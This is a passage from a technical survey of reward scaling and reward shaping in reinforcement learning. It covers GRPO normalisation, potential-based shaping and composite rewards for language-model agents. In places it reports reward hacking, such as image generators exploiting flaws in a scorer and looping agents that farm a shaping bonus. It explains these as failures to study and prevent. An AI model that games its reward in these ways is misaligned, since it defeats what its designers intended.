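where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean removes $b$. Dividing removes $\alpha$ as well, as long as the spread $\alpha s$ is far larger than $\eta$. Smaller differences do eventually produce smaller updates, but by then the division is multiplying them by almost $1/\eta$, which is a million if $\eta = 10^{-6}$.

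With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor on a prompt's reward, so a prompt worth 10 affects the model as much as a prompt worth 1. If situations A and B in the two-cue task are treated as two prompts, the coin-tossing agent's rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, so in large groups every advantage is plus or minus 1. The average first update is then (0, 0.5) instead of (1.125, 1.375), and the misleading cue 1 gains nothing. This helps here because cue 2 is right in both situations, but, as with PopArt, it also removes any priority the designer meant to give A.

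*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target, which sets the scale of the reward. With rewards divided by their spread, the model's abstention curves for different targets nearly coincided, so it had mostly failed to learn to distinguish the targets. Leaving out the division did not consistently improve or harm the model's ability to answer.

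### The objective behind each set of weights

The weight added by division is easiest to see for pass-or-fail rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the weights given to sampled answers determine what the training maximises. For one prompt, let $p$ be the total probability the policy gives to correct answers. The program samples $M$ answers, assigns each answer $y_i$ a weight $Z_i$, and moves the parameters along the average of $Z_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$.

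Pick one of the answers and suppose that $s$ of the other $M-1$ are correct. Its weight is $b_s$ if it is correct and $a_s$ if it is wrong. Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, its expected contribution is

$$b_s\nabla p + a_s\nabla(1-p) = (b_s-a_s)\,\nabla p.$$

Only the gap between the two weights matters. Averaging the gap over the possible values of $s$ gives a function of $p$, which we can write as $h'(p)$. By the chain rule $h'(p)\nabla p = \nabla h(p)$, so the program performs gradient ascent on $h(p)$, averaged over prompts. Designers usually justify their weights as a way to reduce noise, but the weights also determine $h$.

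For plain REINFORCE a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one 0. The gap is always 1, and $h(p) = p$.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains on the average of the correct ones, which gives a correct answer the weight $M/(s+1)$. Averaging over $s$ yields

$$h'(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}.$$

This approaches $1/p$ as $M$ grows, so $h(p)$ approaches $\log p$ plus a constant. A program that keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers optimises exactly $\log p$.

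For GRPO, ignore $\eta$ and replace the group's mean and variance by their true values, $p$ and $p(1-p)$. The gap becomes

$$h'(p) = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}+\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

To integrate, set $p=\sin^2\varphi$. Then $dp = 2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi\,d\varphi$ and the square root equals $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, so $dh = 2\,d\varphi$ and $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

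| Method | Objective | Prompt weight | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, many answers | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, idealised | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

These weights multiply $\nabla p$. For a prompt with its own logit, $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at a success rate of 1 per cent than at 50 per cent. With GRPO's weights, the gradient at 1 per cent is a fifth of the gradient at 50 per cent, and with rejection sampling's weights it is twice as large. GRPO's division therefore narrows the gap between prompts with very low or very high success rates and balanced prompts, but does not reverse it.

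In real groups, the weights vary less with success rate than the table suggests. With 16 answers and a success rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups contain no correct answer and produce no update. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's weight is 3.7 at 1 or 99 per cent and 1.9 at 50 per cent, a ratio of about 2, compared with 5 under the idealised formula. Rejection sampling has a weight of 15 at 1 per cent, compared with 100 in the idealised case.

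When a model cannot improve on every prompt, the objectives can rank the possible improvements differently. Raising one prompt's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent adds 0.44 to GRPO's objective, and raising it from 40 to 60 per cent adds 0.40. Under REINFORCE, the rise from 40 to 60 adds more than twice as much as the rise from 90 to 99, and under $\log p$ it adds more than four times as much. GRPO's division by the spread favours nearly solved prompts as strongly as hard ones, although it is sometimes taken for a preference for hard prompts.

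Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to $p$, but they don't recommend a particular $h$ either. With a single training question, every increasing $h$ gives the same problem. They also all give the same result if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly and training finds that optimum. Davis and Recht compare the dispute between GRPO and REINFORCE to the one between logistic and hinge loss, two standard ways of penalising a classifier's errors, where the better choice varies by task. They allow that $h$ may affect the course of optimisation, and this effect is what matters for a network that stops short of the optimum.

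A designer can also use this analysis to choose an objective first and then derive the weights from it. For any smooth $h$, setting the gap $b_s-a_s$ to $h'(s/(M-1))$ gives an objective that approximates $h$ as the groups grow. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives an objective that is roughly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A larger $\eta$ moves GRPO's objective back towards $p$.

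### Difficulty bias

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops the division in order to make the learning signal steadier, according to *DIVA-GRPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The main objection to dividing is that it creates a difficulty bias. The standard deviation is smallest for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so dividing by it inflates their advantages. In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.9, whereas in an evenly split group every advantage is plus or minus 1. *Cord* (2026), which presents a method for language models that fill in masked text, gives the general rule that a lone success or failure among $K$ answers has a weight of order $\sqrt K$.

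Another reason *Cord* leaves out the division is that the standard deviation depends on the reward of the same answer whose advantage it scales, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged no longer applies. The average update is not the gradient of $p$, but Davis and Recht's result shows that for pass-or-fail rewards it is the exact gradient of another increasing function of $p$. Whether this counts as a bias depends on whether the designer wanted to maximise the average success rate.

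Some distortions in group-based training have causes other than the division. For example, programs often discard groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1 per cent of the time, the remaining groups of 16 each have a mean of at least 6 per cent, so the group mean overstates how well the model does on that prompt. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

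### Noise and near-ties

The division does more damage when small differences in reward are mostly noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study language models that act over several turns, and prove a lower limit on the error of the divided gradient. Let $V$ be the variance of the rewards for a prompt, $\sigma^2$ the noise in them, $K$ the number of rollouts and $g$ the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. The mean squared error is at least

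$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2.$$

If the noise stays the same and the reward variance falls tenfold, this floor rises tenfold. With no noise, the floor is zero and the result is uninformative.

Dividing by the spread of a prompt's rewards scales the signal and the noise in its gradient by the same factor, so its signal-to-noise ratio does not change. The harm arises when the program sums gradients across a batch, because prompts whose rewards barely differ then contribute a larger share of the total.

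*RAGEN-2* describes the opposite danger, in a main argument that uses undivided advantages. When the rewards for a prompt hardly vary, the reward's part of the gradient is weak, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus are about equally strong on every prompt. The penalty and bonus can then push the model towards stock reasoning that looks varied but barely depends on the prompt. Dividing by the spread would strengthen the reward's part of the gradient, but also its noise. Wang and colleagues instead drop prompts with low reward variance from each update. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 21.1 per cent of test puzzles when trained only on the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance, and 11.0 per cent when trained only on the quarter with the lowest.

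Their own comparison of algorithms does not favour dropping the division. GRPO's peak success rate averaged 67.5 per cent across four tasks, compared with 55.8 per cent for Dr. GRPO. Nearly all of the gap came from FrozenLake, a navigation game in which GRPO reached 70.9 per cent and Dr. GRPO 23.2 per cent. On each of the other three tasks, the two were within a point of each other. FrozenLake is the only one of the four with random transitions, so by the noise argument Dr. GRPO should have done better there. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats answers of different lengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division.

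Graded rewards give critics of the division a better case, since a group can then have a small spread without being lopsided. Weng and colleagues score open-ended answers by combining a prompt-specific rubric, an overall quality rating and automatic checks of explicit requirements. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared GRPO's usual advantages with

$$\hat A_i = 6\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

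The versions with and without division behaved similarly at first. Later, the version without division improved faster and peaked higher in both training reward and validation reward on IFEval, a test of instruction following. This is a single comparison, and it used a different reward grader from the paper's main experiments. Weng and colleagues themselves think division is often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards.

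Training image generators on automatic scores causes a similar problem. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two groups of four images with equally spaced scores, one from 0.360 to 0.390 and the other from 0.366 to 0.369. Both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, although the smaller differences may only be error in the scoring model. They argue that training on such differences encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward.

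With only two samples, dividing by the spread discards everything except which one did better. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this case using evolutionary strategies instead of GRPO. These perturb the model's parameters at random and compare the resulting scores. They used two pairs of perturbations per step, three model sizes, two tasks and three seeds. With normalisation, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of size and task, whereas without it none collapsed and five improved. They explain that raw updates shrink as the differences in reward shrink, while normalised updates stay the same size. GRPO usually has larger groups and a far more informative gradient, so the result is better evidence of how the failure can happen than of how likely it is in GRPO.

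### Ways to keep the size of a difference

The simplest repair is Weng and colleagues' fixed factor, which multiplies each reward's difference from the group mean by 6 instead of dividing it by the group's spread. It gives the group (0, 0.5, 1) advantages of −3, 0 and 3, and the group (0.45, 0.5, 0.55) advantages of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Using the same factor for every group matters more than the factor's size. A factor of 6 keeps typical advantages about as large as they were with the division, but under Adam the size should matter little, except that it changes the weight of the advantages relative to terms such as a KL penalty.

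Gao and colleagues keep the division and then multiply by the range of the group's rewards:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{range}} = \frac{\max_j r_j-\min_j r_j}{R_{\max}}\;\hat A_i,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible range. Their motivating case is a reward that pays 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.9 for a fully correct answer. If one answer in five earns anything, its advantage under GRPO is 1.79, whether it earned 0.1 or 0.9. With $R_{\max}=1$, the rescaled advantages are 0.18 and 1.61.

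The two repairs differ when rewards are pass-or-fail. Every group that contains both passes and failures then has the same reward range, so range rescaling keeps GRPO's weighting by success rate and still follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Using a fixed factor removes that weighting and follows the gradient of $p$. If a success earns a reward of 10 on some prompts and 1 on others, both methods restore the tenfold difference, provided $R_{\max}$ is the same for all prompts.

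Sun and colleagues divide rewards by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which protects training from a badly chosen reward scale but preserves the proportions between prompts. They also raise each difference from the group mean to a power above 1, so small differences count for even less than they would without the division.

### The case for dividing

The best theoretical argument for the division is that it adjusts step sizes to suit each prompt. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider the curvature of each prompt's success rate, which measures how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. Long steps may overshoot where curvature is high but save time where it is low. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and reward variance $V=p(1-p)$, they prove that the curvature is at most $4X^2V$, where $X$ measures the size of the model's features.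 Prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails therefore have low curvature and allow longer steps.

This bound holds only at the current parameters, and the curvature can rise during the step, so the bound does not justify dividing by $V$ instead of $\sqrt V$, though it seems to. Ge and colleagues bound the curvature by $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt V$ within a distance of $\sqrt V/X$ from the current parameters. GRPO's step, which is $\frac{2}{5X^2\sqrt V}$ times the gradient, stays inside that region because the gradient's length is at most $2VX$.

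Dividing by the standard deviation $\sqrt V$ makes the guaranteed progress per step $\frac{2}{5\sqrt V}$ times that of REINFORCE. The guarantee is therefore better when the standard deviation is below 0.4, which means a success rate below 20 or above 80 per cent. It is about four times as good at a success rate of 1 per cent and a fifth worse at 50 per cent. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per question, a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features, and no interference between prompts. Assuming exact gradients leaves out the sampling noise that worries critics of the division. The proof also compares only guarantees, and actual speeds may differ.

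Ge and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing rewards by each prompt's own spread did better than either not dividing or dividing by one spread for all prompts. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when reward variances had begun to differ between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the three schemes were not statistically significant.

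*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found the opposite at the smaller size in models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Countdown model | Average accuracy without division | Average accuracy with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The share of problems that the smaller model solved in all 32 attempts also fell, from 0.66 to 0.36. Model size alone cannot explain why these results conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, because both studies used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The Countdown study usually used groups of only four answers, which give a crude estimate of the spread, but no experiment has tested whether this explains the conflict. The results fit Davis and Recht's expectation that the better choice depends on the task.

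### Effects on held-out tasks

There is little evidence on how dividing rewards by their spread affects performance on tasks unlike those in training. Most comparisons test a model on new problems of a kind it was trained on, and none of the experiments above measured which features of a prompt the model came to rely on.

Gao and colleagues' test of range rescaling comes closest to isolating a change in scale, because they added the rescaling to plain GRPO and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 58.6 to 62.9 per cent on the test set of MMK12, the dataset that supplied the training problems for their ablations. It rose by only 0.7 points on MathVista and 0.8 on MathVerse, two other tests of mathematics with images. The paper doesn't report how much these figures varied across training runs, so the two smaller gains could be chance.

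Sun and colleagues report a larger difference on GenEval, which they treat as an out-of-domain test of whether generated images match their descriptions. With FLUX.1 Dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, their method scored 0.67, against 0.54 for a baseline that divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. With a 0.9-billion-parameter generator, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. They attribute the baseline's low score on the larger model to reward hacking. Their method also changes how advantages grow with the difference in reward, so the gain may not come only from removing the division.

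Training can also fail without the division. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, left it out when training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. With groups of two answers per question, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. This happened because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which changes the objective when each answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as it did here. A version that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation could not have fixed the problem, because with two answers it preserves only the order of their rewards.

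## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Besides clipping, rescaling and normalising a task's existing rewards, designers can add new ones. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, so designers also reward progress along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards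 the goal and lost none on the rest.

A bonus that the agent can collect only once rules out this loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which policy is best.

### The potential and the telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes the best policy. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives every state a number, usually a higher one closer to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

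$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Apart from the discount, the agent earns the difference in potential when it climbs and pays it back when it descends.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode of $T$ steps with original return $G$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

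Step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ to the return and the next step subtracts it, so every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the last state has zero potential, shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from the return of every episode that starts in $s_0$. The agent's actions don't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

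An agent starts in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor and moves left or right. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and the potentials of the four cells be 1, 2, 3 and 0. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 then adds $0.9\times2-1 = 0.8$ to the reward, and moving back adds $0.9\times1-2 = -1.1$. The table compares this with a bicycle-style bonus, which adds 1 for every step to the right and subtracts nothing for steps to the left.

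| Behaviour | Original return | With one-sided bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to cell 4 | 0.81 | 3.52 | −0.19 |
| Back to cell 1 once, then to cell 4 | 0.66 | 3.85 | −0.34 |
| Back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever | 0 | 5.26 | −1 |

With the one-sided bonus, a detour earns a higher return than the direct route, and never arriving earns the highest return of the three. Shaping with the potential instead lowers all three returns by exactly 1, the potential of cell 1, so their ranking does not change.

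Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change outside this form, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The wider family of harmless changes that Skalse and colleagues described does not contradict this, because which changes belong to it depends on the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established something similar in 1975.

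### Why terminal states need zero potential

The proof can fail because of the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, since the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. If we leave out the previous state's potential, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$. The agent should now prefer the first state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

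Giving every terminal state a potential of zero solves the problem, because the last step then subtracts the potential the agent has accumulated. In the corridor, the step from cell 3 into the goal earns $1-3=-2$. This makes the columns of the table match, even though a negative reward for reaching the goal seems odd. Grześ applies the rule to any state where a training episode stops, including when the episode reaches its step limit.

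### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The guarantee leaves open how shaping speeds up learning at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, answered this for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step the learner moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

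$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Compare two learners. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its estimates start higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state. If both have the same experiences, the bracket for the first learner is

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

and moving the potentials next to the matching estimates turns it into

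$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big],$$

which is the bracket for the second. The two therefore make identical updates for ever. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, the same for every action in a state, so they also choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that looks only at differences between actions. That covers nearly all rules in common use. Wiewiora concluded that a learner with a table of values can dispense with shaping rewards and simply start from the potential.

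Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the agent's first choice. It starts to affect behaviour after the first update, which passes the next state's potential back to the action that led there. From then on, the agent favours different actions, visits different states and learns from different data.

Shaping also leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged when the update multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the discounted return from that step onwards. The shaping terms telescope, changing that return by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which acts as a baseline and so affects only the noise in the update. With a learned critic, shaping can make a large difference until the critic has learned to account for the potential, after which it makes none.

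The equivalence takes a different form for value networks. Adding a fixed $\Phi(s)$ to a network's output and training the sum on the original rewards gives the network the same gradients as training it on shaped rewards without the addition. Initialising the weights so that the outputs resemble $\Phi$ is not equivalent, because it also changes how an update in one state affects the values of others. A network trained on shaped rewards therefore has to represent $Q-\Phi$ instead of $Q$. If $\Phi$ were the optimal value function, the target would be zero for the best action in every state and negative for the rest, so the network would not need features useful only for distinguishing good states from bad ones. This seems likely to change what networks learn, but the algebra alone doesn't prove that it does.

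### Fitting the potential to the starting values

If shaping acts through starting values, the values that the learner already has must matter too. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how. Let every estimate start at $Q_0$ and every ordinary step pay $r$. The first update raises an action's estimate if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_0$ and lowers it if the reward falls short. For two states with $\Phi(s')>\Phi(s)$, good guidance therefore requires

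$$\begin{aligned} r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) &> (1-\gamma)Q_0 &&\text{(moving up)}\\ r+\gamma\Phi(s)-\Phi(s') &< (1-\gamma)Q_0 &&\text{(moving down)}\\ r+\gamma\Phi(s)-\Phi(s) &\le (1-\gamma)Q_0 &&\text{(staying put)} \end{aligned}$$

Even a perfect potential can fail these conditions. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so the best moves earned exactly 0 and all others earned less. When all the agent's value estimates started at 1 or at −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. If the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. If they start at −1, a poor action tried early can look better than the untried ones, so the agent sticks with it. The agent learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, although its performance took much longer to stabilise.

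Making the potential larger does not help, because the last step has to return it. If reaching the goal should look attractive at first and every other ending unattractive, the potential must satisfy

$$r-(1-\gamma)Q_0 < \Phi(s) < r_{\text{goal}}-(1-\gamma)Q_0.$$

In the corridor with $Q_0=0$, these bounds are 0 and 1, so the potentials of 1, 2 and 3 are too large. Suppose the agent learns with $\alpha=1$, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and walks straight to the goal by chance in its first episode. The estimates for its three moves become 0.8, 0.7 and −2. In the second episode it reaches cell 3 and turns round, because turning back still has an estimate of 0. With potentials of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the best policy is the same, but the estimates after the first episode are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.1, so the agent walks to the goal again.

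What does help is a constant shift. Müller and Kudenko replace $\Phi$ in all non-terminal states by

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s)+\frac{b}{\gamma-1}, \qquad b=(1-\gamma)Q_0-r,$$

which adds $b$ to every reward except the last and so cancels the mismatch with the starting values. The last step settles the account by adding $b/(1-\gamma)$. If every step costs 1 and $Q_0=0$, then $b=1$, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the shift adds 100 to the reward for entering any terminal state, good or bad.

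Their experiments used a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the best route within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift again did best, but some runs learned very fast and others not at all. The program cut episodes off after 250 steps and treated the state where it stopped as terminal, so agents also received the large final reward there, and some kept returning to that state.

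Müller and Kudenko then used DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs per setting:

- In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright, and the potential was higher the straighter the pole stood. Shifts of zero or below beat training without shaping, while positive shifts kept performance close to zero. The exact size of a non-positive shift hardly mattered.
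- In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, each step costs 1, and the potential was the car's speed. Only $b=0$ and $b=1$ solved the task reliably, and $b=1$, the value that the theory recommends, gave the best policies.

The untrained networks' estimates were mostly between −1 and 1, so correcting for the step reward mattered much more than correcting for the starting values. In a network, estimates for states the agent has never visited also drift during training, which makes an exact match impossible.

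### Same best policy, different training runs

A potential can meet the terminal condition and still send an agent in the wrong direction for a long time. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount. The most direct test is in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, where Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents on 9-by-9 grid worlds and changed only the reward. The agent had to pass through a single opening in a wall or a line of deadly lava, and it saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest walkable path. A third group of agents received the same kind of bonus as in the bicycle example, which rewarded approaching the goal and did not penalise retreating.

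The table shows the success rate on held-out maps averaged over the whole of training, with ten runs per entry.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |

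None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned the task. They went round in loops, as the bicycle had. Among the agents whose shaping was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, the shortest-path potential helped greatly on the lava maps, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap. The shortest-path potential points through the gap, while the straight-line potential often points at the lava. On the wall maps, the unshaped agents had little room to improve. With the smaller view, both potentials lowered the average there, although the difference was not statistically significant for the shortest-path potential.

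Agents also entered lava more often with the straight-line potential. During the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava, against 29 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 23 per cent without shaping. The zero-potential rule explains this. Both potentials start at −1 and rise towards 0 at the goal, but lava also has a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about +0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total over the whole episode either way, so shaping never makes lava the best choice, but an untrained agent receives the +0.5 first.

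Three of the ten shortest-path agents with the small view never learned the wall task and ended up in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the negative potential, which gives an agent a small positive reward, $(\gamma-1)\Phi$, even for standing still. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. They raised the potential by 1, which makes the reward for standing still negative, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause remains unknown. The critic may be unable to infer the potential from its narrow view, because the potential depends on the agent's position on the full map. The reward normalisation in their PPO program may also be responsible, since it rescales the shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also treats reward normalisation, along with stored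 experience and learned critics, as a feature of modern training under which the classical guarantee has to hold.

### Potentials that are wrong or keep changing

The guarantee is most valuable when the designer cannot trust the guidance. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision-language model to compare pairs of camera images of a simulated robot arm and pick the one that showed the arm closer to completing a task. Its choices were correct between 48 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task, while always picking the same image would be correct about 50 per cent of the time. They used a second network to turn these choices into a potential, which they kept below 0.9 because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

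A rival method added a reward learned from such labels directly to the task reward, without using a potential. It interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks and could settle on inferior policies. The potential-based version learned faster than the unshaped agent on all five. In a separate test on opening a door, with 20 runs per setting, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a labeller of known accuracy. Agents still learned the task when every label was wrong, which is consistent with the theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. These agents tended to start more slowly than unshaped ones but later overtook them, perhaps because misguided exploration covers more ground than aimless exploration.

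The potential in this system changes as new labels arrive, so Wiewiora's equivalence to fixed starting values no longer holds, but earlier theory extends the guarantee of an unchanged best policy to changing potentials. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own current value estimate, multiplied by a factor $\eta$, as the potential. On 40 Atari games, a factor of about 2 gave the best overall learning curve. The paper's convergence proof covers positive factors only up to $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 for $\gamma=0.99$, far below the factor that worked best.

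### Ties, unseen states and learned features

The theorem concerns only the returns of policies in the decision problem the designer specified, so it doesn't determine which of several equally good policies an agent will learn. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal, one through a red door and one through a blue door, and the potential rises faster on the way to the red one. The routes have equal returns with or without shaping, but the shaped agent will probably find the red route first and keep to it. An agent trained without shaping might settle on either. If the goal in a new building is behind the blue door only, the two agents may behave differently, even though both were optimal in training.

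Unseen states raise a similar problem. Shaping affects the network only through transitions that the agent makes. Because $Q$ and $Q-\Phi$ are different functions, value networks fitted to them can rank the actions identically in every training state and still extrapolate differently elsewhere. Both arguments are inferences from how training works, and few measurements exist to test them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested their agents on held-out maps, but these came from the same generator as the training maps, so the scores mainly measure how well each agent had learned the task. They did not examine which features the networks used.

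*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) comes closer to a test of transfer. It trains a separate network to predict rewards, then uses that network's internal representation, its predictions as shaping rewards, or both, in environments that differ from the original. In one simple environment, the representation without shaping learned fastest, and the versions with shaping did significantly worse. After a harder change of environment, all the PPO agents did badly, though a version with shaping had the highest mean reward among them. Because the representation came from reward prediction and not from training on shaped rewards, we can't tell from these results how shaping affects an agent's own features. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues instead use shaping to transfer an old policy to a new task.

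In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) proposed an experiment directly relevant to generalisation. Children or agents explore a maze with either a trail of rewards along the path to the goal or a reward only at the goal, and later have to find the goal with the best route blocked. They predicted that those who had followed the trail would take longer, and that some agents might never arrive. In preliminary data from children aged four to six, the trail reduced exploration but did not hurt performance once the route was blocked. They reported no results for agents, and the trail rewards were not potential-based.

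## Dense, sparse and combined rewards for language model agents

A language model agent works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a flight database and reading the results. An untrained model may learn nothing from a sparse reward, which is given only for complete success, because it may not succeed once in hundreds of attempts. A dense reward gives partial credit along the way. Designers usually score several things they want and add up the scores, and they rarely use potentials to guide the agent. A typical sum includes points for a correct result, partial credit for a partly correct one, points for a format that the grading program can read, and sometimes points for length.

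Sums like this lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but changing their weights often doesn't change the best policy. For example, an answer that is both well formatted and correct earns the maximum reward under any positive weights. The weights still affect what the model learns first, and therefore what it has learned when training stops.

### What the weights do in a normalised group

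Let $f$ be 1 for a well-formatted answer and 0 for any other, and let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward is $w_f f + w_c c$, GRPO's advantage is

$$\hat A = \frac{w_f\,(f-\bar f)+w_c\,(c-\bar c)}{\operatorname{std}(w_f f+w_c c)}.$$

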